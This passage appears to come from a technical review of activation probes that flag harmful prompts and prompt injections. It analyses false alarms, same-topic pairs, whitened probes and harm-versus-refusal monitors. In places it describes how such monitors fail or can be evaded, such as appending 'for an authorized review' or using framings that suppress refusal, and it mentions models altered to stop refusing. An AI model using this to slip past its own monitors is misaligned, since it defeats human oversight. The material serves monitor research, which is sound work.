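The solution is a ≈ 3.4 and b ≈ 1.8, so form has about twice the weight of content. The probe would still rank a harmful original above a cleaned prompt with probability Φ(1.8/√2), or about 0.9, so a false-alarm rate near 80% is compatible with a good ranking. The model is a simplification, and b covers everything that cleaning removed, including topic and alarming words.

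The same combination has appeared in practice on a related task. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes meant to detect instructions planted in the output of an AI agent's tools. It compares each attack with a clean twin, which is the same tool output at the same point in the conversation without the planted instruction. In two sets of test applications, a standard probe flagged 80% and 70% of the clean twins, although its AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their twins was 0.87 and 0.90. The probe also flagged at least 94% of harmless look-alikes, which copy an attack's position and formatting but make an innocent request. In the standard training data, no harmless example had the formatting of an attack, so nothing trained the probe to ignore that formatting.

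### Alarming words in safe questions

Wang and colleagues tested whether their probes react to trigger words by applying the probes to the safe questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions as harmful.

Those rates are far above the 5% to 21% of Dolly prompts that the probes flagged in the earlier experiment, so an unfamiliar source alone probably doesn't explain them. But XSTest prompts are also all questions, and a probe trained on harmful questions and harmless commands might flag them for that reason. The paper gives only the overall range, not the rates for each model or training set. A simple control would be to replace "kill" with "stop" in the same question and measure how far the score falls.

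A method can also rank prompts perfectly and still have a high false-alarm rate on XSTest. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) scores prompts by how far the angle of their activations deviates from that of normal prompts, without training a classifier. In six versions of two small Qwen models, every harmful prompt scored above every safe XSTest prompt (AUROC 1.000). The safe XSTest prompts scored slightly higher than ordinary prompts in two of the versions and lower in the other four. In those two versions, a threshold just above the scores of ordinary prompts could therefore produce many false alarms, although a higher threshold would produce none.

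This does not refute Wang and colleagues, because the methods and models are too different. Their XSTest result does show that their probes, at their learned thresholds, would block many legitimate questions. It is still unknown whether those probes could have separated the questions from real attacks at another threshold.

### What the models answer when asked

Wang and colleagues tested whether the probes might fail because the models themselves cannot recognise harm. They asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The models were right on 99.8% to 100% of prompts from Alpaca and Dolly, and 96.5% to 99.8% of those from AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding.

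The first half of that conclusion needs better evidence. A model could answer correctly on these ordinary prompts from topic alone, and the paper reports no answers for cleaned prompts or for XSTest. But the answers do rule out one explanation for the probes' poor results, that HarmBench requests are too obscure for the model to see what is wrong with them.

Asking the model directly for a judgment also changes what it computes. The probe uses activations from the end of the user's prompt, before the model has been asked to judge anything. David and Fomin added such a request after the user's message and applied the probe at the end of the request. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC for HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. In Gemma-4-12B, it raised the AUROC of directions used to classify prompts from a source left out of training from 0.74 to 0.93. Without the request, the corresponding AUROC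 was already 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen. Different sources therefore don't always need different directions, which suggests that probes can learn more than the peculiarities of each dataset.

In discussing the findings of Wang and colleagues, David and Fomin point out that their own instruction to choose between "A" and "B" also improved ranking. It contains no attack vocabulary, so the improvement can't depend on trigger words in the instruction. They are more cautious about phrasing, because the text they added is itself an instructional pattern.

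Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions in which they vary most, and harmful prompts landed near their cleaned versions. This fits the view that form accounts for much of the variation. But the plot covers only a few of the thousands of directions. The others could still encode harm, and a probe needs only one direction that separates the classes.

### Removing the predictive words

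*The Illusion of Intent*, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes linear probes as sophisticated keyword counters. It reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models after highly predictive words were removed. Only the abstract appears to be public, and it doesn't explain how the words were removed.

An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the probes reversed the ranking rather than lost the signal: they tended to score harmless prompts above harmful ones. If the removal deleted every word that a pure keyword counter counts, the counter would give all prompts the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Some other cue must therefore have remained in the prompts and led the probes to rank them in the wrong order.

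Deleting the words could itself have created that cue. Suppose harmful prompts average 15 words and harmless ones 12, and a probe gives longer prompts higher scores. If five words are deleted from each harmful prompt and none from the harmless ones, the harmful prompts average 10 words and tend to score below the harmless ones. Replacing the deleted words with words typical of harmless prompts could have a similar effect.

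Removing words from a prompt can also remove the harm. For example, "how to build a bomb" is no longer a dangerous request without its last word. If researchers still label the shortened prompt as harmful, a probe that correctly gives it a low score will appear to have failed.

To interpret the fall, a reader would need to know:

- how the researchers chose the words, and whether they used the test prompts to do so
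- whether they deleted or replaced them, and whether they did this in both classes
- whether anyone checked the labels afterwards
- whether the probes were the original ones or new ones fitted to the edited prompts
- how far AUROC falls when the same number of random words disappears from each prompt

The random deletion matters most, because it would separate the effect of losing particular words from the effect of damaging the text. As it stands, the abstract is evidence that editing words can drastically change a probe's ranking, but it doesn't establish that the probes count keywords.

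### Pairs with the same vocabulary

The second test in the abstract, which avoids the problem of damaged text, uses harmless and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. To illustrate, "Help the guard stop the thief" and "Help the thief stop the guard" contain the same words, so any classifier that counts single words must give them the same score. A probe that separates them has to use word order, and hence something about who does what. According to the abstract, which gives no figure, such pairs expose further weaknesses in standard probes.

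Its proposed remedy, Contrastive Intent Probing, trains the probe on pairs. The abstract doesn't give the training objective, but a common choice for paired examples is the loss

L = −log σ(s(x⁺) − s(x⁻))

where x⁺ is the harmful member of a pair and x⁻ the harmless one. For a linear probe, the offset cancels and the difference in scores is w · (z(x⁺) − z(x⁻)). Any coordinate with the same value in both members contributes nothing, so a probe can't reduce the loss by giving weight to a word that they share. A penalty on large weights then pushes the weight on such a coordinate towards zero. With unpaired training data, the same word could reduce the loss just by being more common in the harmful class.

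In a preliminary pilot study, this training made the probe substantially more robust on same-vocabulary pairs. The result is encouraging, but the test pairs resemble the training pairs, and there is no figure for harmful prompts written by other people. A probe trained on pairs could also learn the writing habits of whoever wrote the harmful versions.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* applies the same principle with an ordinary logistic regression, adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds whole datasets from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. It also keeps each group of related prompts entirely in training or entirely in testing, as Tsatsos's test on XSTest does.

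### Form, words and topic

Form has the best support of the three cues. The cleaned and paraphrased prompts are both harmless, but the probes flagged most of one set and few of the other. Odd substitutes may explain part of this difference, but form would be unimportant only if they explained nearly all of it. The evidence for trigger words is weaker because the XSTest result has no control for question form and the abstract of *The Illusion of Intent* leaves out how the words were removed.

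The experiments that provide the strongest evidence against these probes detecting harm also provide evidence against them detecting topic. In the cleaning experiment, replacing a bomb with bread changes the subject from weapons to baking, so a probe that relied mainly on topic would not have flagged the cleaned request. The probes flagged most such requests. A probe that relied mainly on topic should also have caught many HarmBench prompts after training on another harmful collection, to the extent that the two collections cover the same subjects.

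But these probes had small training sets in which form predicted the label almost perfectly. With a more varied training set, form becomes a less reliable cue, and a probe may rely on topic instead because topic still predicts the label. None of these experiments tests for that, because cleaning removes the harm, the topic and the alarming words together, and XSTest's safe questions often differ in subject from the requests they imitate. To test whether a probe responds to harm beyond topic, a researcher has to keep the subject fixed and change only what the user wants done.

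## Same-topic pairs that differ only in the requested action

In *The Entanglement Wall*, first published in July 2026, Schwarz keeps the subject fixed and changes the requested action. He trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca and applied them unchanged to 450 same-topic pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request. A probe that responds only to topic would score both requests about equally. Schwarz's probes scored the harmful request higher in most pairs, but most of the harmless requests also scored above the threshold.

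### The pairs and the probes

Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled every candidate pair. He accepted a pair only if both requests had the same concrete topic and a comparable form, and it was clear which action was harmful. He doesn't publish the requests because some are dangerous. An invented example is "Write a phone script that gets pensioners to read out their bank codes" paired with "Write a training script that teaches bank staff to spot callers who ask pensioners for their bank codes".

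The pairs form four sets with no requests in common. The main set has 70 pairs, seven in each of ten categories. A Qwen model drafted these requests, which are 20 to 38 words long. Schwarz first reviewed them without knowing which request in each pair was meant to be harmful or how any probe had scored them. The other three sets, of 120, 217 and 43 pairs, serve as checks.

Schwarz tested five chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each, he fitted a mean-difference probe, set a threshold meant to catch about 95% of harmful prompts, and then kept both fixed. The table compares the probes' performance on broad data (320 new AdvBench prompts and the 250 safe XSTest questions) and on the 70 main pairs.

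| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful members flagged | Harmless members flagged | XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
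| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

The probes had high hit rates on the pairs (0.943 to 1.000), but they also had high false-alarm rates (0.686 to 0.986). The Llama probe flagged 139 of the 140 requests, which is almost the same as blocking everything. No probe had a false-alarm rate above 0.012 on XSTest, so checking for false alarms only on XSTest would not have revealed this failure.

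Schwarz's probes also flagged far fewer of the safe questions in XSTest than the probes of Wang and colleagues, which flagged 40% to 80% of them. Alarming words therefore don't set off every probe trained on ordinary prompts. But Schwarz's probes may have done well on XSTest partly because its prompts are questions, unlike the commands in AdvBench. This difference in form should help much less on the pairs, because the two prompts in each pair are phrased similarly.

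The other three sets gave similar results. AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the broad data, and the false-alarm rates ranged from 0.465 to 1.000. The July version of Schwarz's paper reported even lower AUROCs for three models, 0.656 to 0.819 on 70 pairs selected with a guard model and 0.590 to 0.690 on a full set of 163.

### Right order, no common threshold

The Qwen 2.5 7B probe put 65 of 70 pairs in the right order, yet it flagged 57 of the harmless requests. These results are compatible because ordering a pair requires only a comparison between its two members, while a threshold has to work for all pairs at once. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

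| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Forged cheques | 7 | 6 |
| Burglary | 5 | 4 |
| Cheating in exams | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but a harmless question about malware scores higher than a request for help with a burglary. With a threshold of 2.5, the probe catches all four harmful requests but also flags three of the four harmless ones. With a threshold of 8.5, it flags no harmless requests but catches only the harmful request about malware. Across all 16 comparisons of a harmful request with a harmless one, the harmful request scores higher in 10, so the AUROC is 0.625.

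The balanced error is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests flagged. In this example, no single threshold gets it below 0.375, and flagging everything gives 0.5. A separate threshold for each topic would classify every request correctly, but the monitor would have to recognise the topic and already have a suitable threshold for it.

Tsatsos advises anyone who deploys a probe to recalibrate its threshold on their own data. Schwarz tested how much this would help. He divided the pairs into five parts and tested each part with the threshold that gave the lowest balanced error on the other four. The resulting balanced error ranged from 0.229 to 0.329. Llama's error had been 0.493 at the original threshold, and Qwen 2.5 32B's fell from 0.371 to 0.229. Across the five models, recalibration removed between a third and a half of the error. The remaining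 error comes mainly from harmful and harmless requests whose scores overlap, as in the example.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how much of a score comes from what the members of a pair have in common. Suppose a harmless request in pair i scores tᵢ plus noise, and its harmful partner scores tᵢ + d plus noise. The term tᵢ stands for everything the two requests share and has a standard deviation of τ across pairs. The noise is separate for each request and has a standard deviation of ν. If all these quantities are normally distributed, then

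share of pairs in the right order = Φ(d / √(2ν²))

AUROC ≈ Φ(d / √(2(τ² + ν²)))

Within a pair, tᵢ cancels, so only the noise can reverse the order of the two scores. Between pairs, tᵢ adds to the spread and lowers AUROC. The observed values of 0.829 and 0.701 for Llama imply that tᵢ accounts for about 69% of the variance in each class's scores, compared with about 46% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The same statistical model predicts balanced errors of about 0.35 for Llama and 0.22 for Qwen at the best threshold, close to the 0.329 and 0.229 that Schwarz measured.

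The shared part could be topic, but paired requests also resemble each other in phrasing and probably in length. Schwarz tested whether broad category could account for it by leaving all the scores unchanged and matching each harmful request with a random harmless one from the same category. For Llama, the share of pairs in the right order fell from 0.829 to 0.712, almost as low as the AUROC. The fall was statistically clear in four models and borderline in Qwen 2.5 32B. Belonging to the same category therefore explains little of the shared part.

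These probes therefore resemble the mixed reader in the two-cue model. Their scores rise on average when the requested action becomes harmful, so they don't depend on topic alone. But differences between pairs are large enough to hide much of that rise.

### Criteria set in advance

Readers could disagree about whether an AUROC of 0.8 is a failure or a moderate success, so Schwarz specified beforehand what would count as an "entanglement wall". The probe first had to do well on broad data, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for AUROC at or above 0.95. All five passed. The probe then had to meet four further conditions, also judged by the ends of the confidence intervals. The table shows the lower end of each interval, with the required value in the column heading.

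| Model | Drop in AUROC (above 0.10) | Pairs in the right order (above 0.50) | Balanced error, recalibrated (above 0.20) | False-alarm rate (above 0.20) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.743 | 0.271 | 0.923 | Met |
| Mistral 7B | 0.187 | 0.800 | 0.271 | 0.923 | Met |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.130 | 0.857 | 0.171 | 0.703 | Mixed |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.125 | 0.857 | 0.229 | 0.901 | Met |
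| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.086 | 0.857 | 0.171 | 0.564 | Mixed |

A probe could also have met the last condition through a low hit rate on the pairs or a high false-alarm rate on XSTest, but none needed to. The condition on pair order ensures that the scores retain some of the distinction between the prompts in a pair. Without it, a probe that scored the pairs at random would also qualify, although its scores would have lost that distinction rather than mixed it with something else.

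Schwarz also defined the opposite result in advance, with conditions including a hit rate of at least 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.20. None of the five probes met that definition. The two Qwen probes count as mixed because their balanced error may be below 0.20 with a recalibrated threshold. At the original thresholds, they still flagged 69% and 81% of the harmless requests. Since the criteria apply to each probe separately, finding the problem in three of the five probes doesn't imply that 60% of models have it.

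### Other classifiers make the opposite mistake

The mean-difference probe is simple, so a better classifier might have avoided these errors. Schwarz trained three alternatives on the same activation vectors: logistic regression, a support vector machine that allows a curved boundary, and a small neural network. He set their thresholds by the same rule and again used no pairs for training. The table gives the range over the five models.

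| Classifier | AUROC, pairs | Harmful members flagged | Harmless members flagged | Balanced error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% | 0.229–0.329 |
| Logistic regression | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% | 0.164–0.300 |
| Support vector machine | 0.726–0.803 | 20–57% | 1–21% | 0.229–0.379 |
| Neural network | 0.778–0.876 | 29–53% | 0–6% | 0.179–0.357 |

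The alternatives flag far fewer harmless requests, but they catch only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones, compared with 92% to 97% of new AdvBench prompts at the same thresholds. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when they moved probes from one harmful collection to another.

All four classifiers received the same vectors, and their thresholds came from the same 100 harmful prompts. Yet the mean-difference probe scores nearly all the paired requests above its threshold, while the other three score most of them below theirs. A high false-alarm rate on same-topic requests therefore depends on how a classifier combines the activations, not on the activations alone. An ordinary test does not show the direction of the error.

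Logistic regression also ranks the pairs better than the mean-difference probe does in every model, putting 66 to 68 of the 70 pairs in the right order. In four of the five models, its balanced error after recalibration is below 0.20. Schwarz did not apply his full criteria to these classifiers, but at least those four would have failed the requirement that the confidence interval lie entirely above 0.20, because their estimates are below it. The "wall" is partly a product of the mean-difference method, though AUROC is lower on the pairs than on the broad data for every classifier and model.

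### What a retrained probe can read

So far, every probe had learned from ordinary prompts. To find out whether the activations contain a better signal, Schwarz trained new classifiers on the labels of the pairs themselves, using three of the models. He kept both members of each pair together when dividing the data, so that no classifier was trained on one member and tested on the other. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995, with a balanced error of 0.036 to 0.114.

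For Llama, the transferred mean-difference probe has an AUROC of 0.701, and a logistic regression trained on pair labels has 0.994. The model does distinguish the two actions, and a probe trained on suitable examples can decode the difference. That high score doesn't make the transferred probe a reliable monitor, because it still separates the actions poorly.

But the comparison changes more than the labels. The transferred probe takes the maximum over all of a request's tokens, whereas the retrained classifiers use the activation at the last token, and at a different layer. The last token can combine information from the whole request, so part of the improvement may come from using a better position. Testing a transferred probe at the same position and layer would show how much, but Schwarz didn't do this.

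A further experiment narrows the gap without using any pair labels for training. Schwarz assembled a reference collection of 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and fitted a whitened version of the mean-difference probe to about three quarters of it:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary within each class and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which prompts of the same class differ a lot. Suppose the class means differ by 3 on a coordinate that follows topic and by 1 on a coordinate that follows the requested action. The plain probe gives topic three times as much weight as action. If the variances within each class are 9 and 0.25, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the whitened probe gives topic a weight of 3/9, or 0.33, and action a weight of 1/0.25,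 or 4. This works only if each class in the training data includes varied topics, which the 43 categories are meant to provide.

Across the three models, the whitened probe had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 main pairs, and it ordered all 70 pairs correctly in each model. Schwarz then chose thresholds on a held-out part of the reference collection and applied them unchanged.

| Test set | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
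|---|---|---|
| Reference collection, held-out part | 95% | 0.2% |
| Main 70 pairs | 94–97% | 16–26% |
| Other three sets of pairs | 81–91% | 5–14% |

The new probe's false-alarm rate of 16% to 26% is far below the original probes' 69% to 99%, but it is still too high for a system that refuses requests outright. It is also about a hundred times the rate on the collection used to set the threshold. The results may be optimistic, because Schwarz picked this method for the threshold test already knowing that it ranked the pairs well. The new probe also differs from the old one in several ways at once, including its training data, its pooling and the chat format of its prompts, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. The result still shows that a linear probe can do much better on same-topic requests than one trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, even if it never trains on the pairs.

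### Verbal clues in the pairs

Schwarz also trained text-only baselines, which count words or short sequences of characters. He trained each twice, once on AdvBench and Alpaca and once on the pairs.

| Text-only baseline | AUROC, broad data | AUROC on the pairs, trained on ordinary prompts | AUROC on the pairs, trained on pair labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.976 | 0.535 | 0.955 |
| Characters | 0.987 | 0.567 | 0.954 |

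After training on ordinary prompts, the baselines performed close to chance on the pairs. The character baseline flagged 55 harmful and 56 harmless requests. The activation probes, trained on the same prompts, had AUROCs of 0.701 to 0.860, so they had learned something about the requests beyond AdvBench's vocabulary. This is evidence against the view that probes merely count keywords.

The last column shows that a classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.955, so the harmful and harmless prompts in the pairs must differ systematically in their words. A retrained probe could have learned these differences, in which case its AUROC of 0.98 or more would be weak evidence that the activations represent harm. A classifier built on sentence embeddings also reached 0.908.

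Such clues can appear even in well-made pairs. A request has to express its action in words, and legitimate requests about dangerous subjects often contain words such as "analyse", "review" or "authorized". A classifier that learned to treat these words as signs of a harmless request would be right on most of the pairs, and for a fairly good reason. But an attacker could easily fool it by adding "for an authorized review" to any request. The language model that drafted the pairs may also have introduced clues by writing harmful requests in one style and harmless ones in another.

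Two comparisons give conflicting evidence on whether the retrained probes use more than words. The probes had lower balanced error on the main pairs (0.036 to 0.114) than the text-only classifiers (0.121 to 0.200), which suggests that they do. But in a separate analysis, Schwarz added predictions from activations to a classifier that already had the text features, and its performance did not improve. AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.005, and every confidence interval for the change included zero.

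Retrained probes also kept AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217 pairs, so they hadn't just memorised quirks of the 70 pairs. But all the sets went through the same kind of drafting and the same reviewer, so they may contain the same clues. A stricter test would use pairs with identical vocabulary, like those *The Illusion of Intent* describes, or pairs by writers who didn't work on the training data.

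Asking a model directly provides some evidence that it can tell the actions apart. Schwarz showed 151 of the pairs to Qwen 2.5 32B and asked which request would do more harm if fulfilled. He asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and the model chose correctly in 295 of 302 cases. The model's mean-difference probe ordered only 132 of the 151 pairs correctly. The model had an easier task than the probe, because it saw both requests side by side and had been told to judge their harm. It could also have relied on words such as "authorized". Still, the probe's errors on these pairs generally can't be explained by the model being unable to recognise which action is worse.

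### Does a probe detect risk without judging context?

The paper's subtitle calls probes "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". "Risk detectors" fits the results well for the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, which scored harmless requests about dangerous subjects much higher than XSTest questions. In all five models, the middle 80% of scores for the harmless requests in the pairs lay entirely above the middle 80% for XSTest. Such a score could help find conversations that deserve a closer look, as in a system where a flag only triggers a second check.

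The second half covers two kinds of context, and the experiments test only one of them. The pairs test whether a probe responds to the action, and any authorization, stated in the text. Schwarz's relation H = h(T, I, C) also includes facts outside the text, such as whether the user really has permission. The pairs don't test these, because the label always follows from the request as written. The transferred probes do poorly, but the whitened and retrained ones do much better. The results therefore support a general claim about probes less firmly than the narrower claim that this training method doesn't produce a probe that separates legitimate from harmful work on a topic.

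Schwarz notes that the pairs are synthetic and can't show how often legitimate requests of this kind occur in real traffic. That frequency matters because a monitor that flags nearly all of them may cause little trouble for a recipe service but be useless for a security company. He also notes that he was the only human reviewer. A blinded automated check of his labels changed the results little but gave weaker evidence that the paired requests had the same form. If their forms differ, the probes could be ordering some pairs correctly because of form instead of harm.

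The Llama and the smaller Qwen models are community versions whose publishers had altered the weights to suppress refusals. The Llama probe met the criteria and the Qwen probe had mixed results, but both outcomes also occurred among the unaltered models. With only five models, which also differ in size and training, Schwarz can't isolate the effect of the alteration or of size. The two largest models had the smallest drops in AUROC, yet one of them flagged 97% of the harmless requests.

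### Spreading the evidence over many tokens

A probe that takes the maximum over tokens can give a whole request a high score because of one word. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this in probes for biological and chemical weapons, where experts and attackers use much of the same vocabulary. Its probes score a conversation token by token as the model reads and writes it. They build on a probe developed for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers that averages the scores of the last 16 tokens. In training, the highest averages count most, so a single short passage can dominate.

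He and colleagues instead train on the mean of the K highest averages:

z = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, summed over the K windows with the highest scores

Here z̄ₜ is the average score of the 16-token window that ends at token t, and K is 8. Suppose instead that K is 4, and that a harmless conversation with one alarming term has window scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1, while a harmful one has 5, 5, 5 and 5. The harmless conversation ranks higher by maximum score (9 against 5) but lower by mean score (3 against 5). Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so a strong enough term can still raise several scores at once. A second change therefore penalises uneven scores within harmless training conversations. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made the probe slightly worse, probably because a harmful passage can rightly score higher than the text around it.

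To test whether probes react to keywords, the team combined 64 biology terms, such as the names of toxins, with 12 innocent settings. These included crossword clues, translations, corrections of typing errors and questions about a word's origin. One language model wrote a prompt for each combination, and another rated how suspicious it looked. The team kept only the 448 prompts with the lowest suspicion rating.

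All the probes and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on these prompts than on the usual biology tests. The new probe had a higher AUROC than the probe it builds on, by 1.5 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 points for Qwen3-8B. He et al. don't report how many of the 448 prompts either probe would flag at a fixed threshold. A probe can have a high AUROC and still have a high false-alarm rate, as Schwarz's results show, so these gains don't establish that the new probe is usable on such prompts.

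The improvement was larger elsewhere, especially at strict thresholds. The team's main measure is a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the lowest ones more weight. On the usual biology tests with Llama, this measure rose from 65.4% to 78.8% when the probe used the mean of the highest windows, and to 82.2% with the penalty. Averaging over 16 windows instead of 8 gave worse results because it included passages without evidence.

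The chemistry tests show the effect of topic more clearly. They compare one fixed set of harmful requests with several harmless sets, including real chat messages about chemistry and random messages about other subjects. The table gives the same strict version of AUROC.

| Model | Original probe, random chat | Original probe, chemistry chat | New probe, random chat | New probe, chemistry chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
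| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.7% | 63.9% | 87.6% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 61.7% | 86.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.7% | 72.4% | 89.1% | 76.8% |

The new probe is better in every comparison, but most of the gap between chemistry and random chat remained. A probe that had become less sensitive to topic should have a smaller gap. The gap went from 19.8 to 19.6 percentage points for Llama, and shrank by about 2 points for Qwen3 and 4 for Gemma-2, even though the training data contained harmless questions on topics related to the harmful ones. Topic doesn't fully explain the gap, because the new probe scored 98% or more against chemistry, biology and physics questions from school and college exams. Chat messages probably resemble the harmful requests in form as well as in topic.

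The original probe wrongly flagged a novelist who asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was a believable name for an invented disease, but the new one did not. Most of the probes, including the new one, wrongly flagged players who wanted advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. He and colleagues also found that performance still fell in long professional conversations full of technical terms. Requiring evidence from several passages helps when one alarming word appears in an otherwise ordinary conversation, but it can't help much when a biologist discusses bacteria throughout, because every passage then contains the topic.

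## Telling harm from the model's own decision to refuse

A probe can score the harmful request in a same-topic pair higher without reading harm. Safety-trained models usually refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one, so a probe that only predicts refusal would rank them the same way. On held-out prompts from familiar sources, the 15 chat models that Mishra and colleagues tested refused a median of 94% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. At those rates, scoring every refused prompt 1 and every answered prompt 0 would give an AUROC of about 0.965.

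A probe that reads the model's decision to refuse would be a poor monitor, since flagging a request that the model was going to refuse anyway prevents nothing. If a clever framing stops the model from refusing, it also lowers the probe's score, so the probe misses the requests that most need catching. Llorente-Saguer's probes did almost as well on chat models after their refusal direction was removed, but that doesn't show what a given probe tracks in a model that still refuses. To find out, researchers need to test the probe on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

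### Two positions in the prompt

Before a chat model processes a request, software wraps it in a template of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last template token, just before the reply. By both positions, the model has processed the whole request, so either could carry information about all of it.

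They worked with three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each position and layer, they averaged the activations h of harmful instructions that the model refused, and separately those of harmless instructions that it answered. They then scored the prompts on which harm and refusal disagree:

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

A positive score means that the prompt lies closer to the group of harmful prompts that the model refused. At the end of the instruction, most harmful prompts that the model answered scored above zero, and most harmless prompts that it refused scored below. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, although only in the later layers in Llama 2. The activations therefore grouped mainly by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal just before the reply.

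The prompts may group by harm partly because the refused and answered harmless prompts are written alike. All the refused ones came from XSTest, as did some of the answered ones.

The evidence from deleting the template tokens after the instruction has not held up well either. When Zhao and colleagues deleted these tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from 96–100% to 59–85%, which suggested that the decision to refuse formed only there. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that the drop mostly reflected incoherent replies. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful prompts counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model had actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

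The direction that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the instruction also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. The team then asked the model whether requests from this category were harmful, while steering it away from harm. The model answered "No" every time when steered with the category's own direction, but only 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning. Zhao and colleagues infer that models represent different types of risk separately. Directions that contain topic as well as harm would produce the same result, because the harmful examples in a category share a subject that the harmless examples lack.

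### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned this finding into a monitor called Latent Guard. It averages the difference in cosines over all L layers at the end of the instruction:

Δ(x) = (1/L) Σₗ [cos(hₗ, μₗ⁺) − cos(hₗ, μₗ⁻)]

Here μₗ⁺ and μₗ⁻ are the mean activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples at layer l. Latent Guard flags a prompt if Δ is positive. Like the mean-difference probe, it needs no optimisation.

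The team tested Latent Guard on prompts that the underlying model had handled wrongly, and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta that reads only the text. Each cell gives Latent Guard's result first.

| Model | Successful persuasion attacks caught | Other answered harmful requests caught | Refused harmless requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 45.5% | 100% / 84.4% |
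| Llama 3 8B | 65.0% / 6.8% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 78.5% / 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.0% / 17.8% | 54.6% / 59.4% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

Latent Guard did better in eight of the nine comparisons. Fine-tuning a model on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests made it start answering new harmful requests, but hardly changed their average Latent Guard score, Δ. If the score only predicted refusal, it would have fallen.

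It did much worse on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught 34% and 32% of the unsafe prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47% and raised fewer false alarms. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of the sexual content. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the same dataset raised this to 94.1%. If Δ measured harm in general, its detection rate should depend less on whether the examples cover the subject being tested.

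### A judgment and a plan

In the decomposition s(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + ε, s is the monitor's score, J is the model's judgment of the request, and P is the model's plan to refuse. Mishra and colleagues call a monitor faithful to the extent that J dominates its score. A faithful monitor can still be inaccurate, because the model's judgment may be wrong.

The score alone doesn't reveal a and b, so the team tested something that should be true if the score is faithful. Among prompts with the same harm label that other models refuse equally often, a faithful score should not help predict whether this model refuses. The test has to account for other models' refusals because some requests look more harmful than others, and most models refuse those more often. Even a word-count classifier with no access to the model tended to score refused harmful prompts higher than answered ones, with an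 AUROC of 0.62.

Their main statistic compares two models, A and B, using only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score separates the prompts that A refused from those that A answered, and π_BA the same for B's score and B's refusals. Then

Π_AB = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Suppose the models disagree on five prompts. In the first case, both monitors give the same scores. In the second, each monitor adds 3 points whenever its own model refuses.

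| Prompt | Refused by | Shared score | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| 2 | A | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | B | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | B | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1 | 4 |

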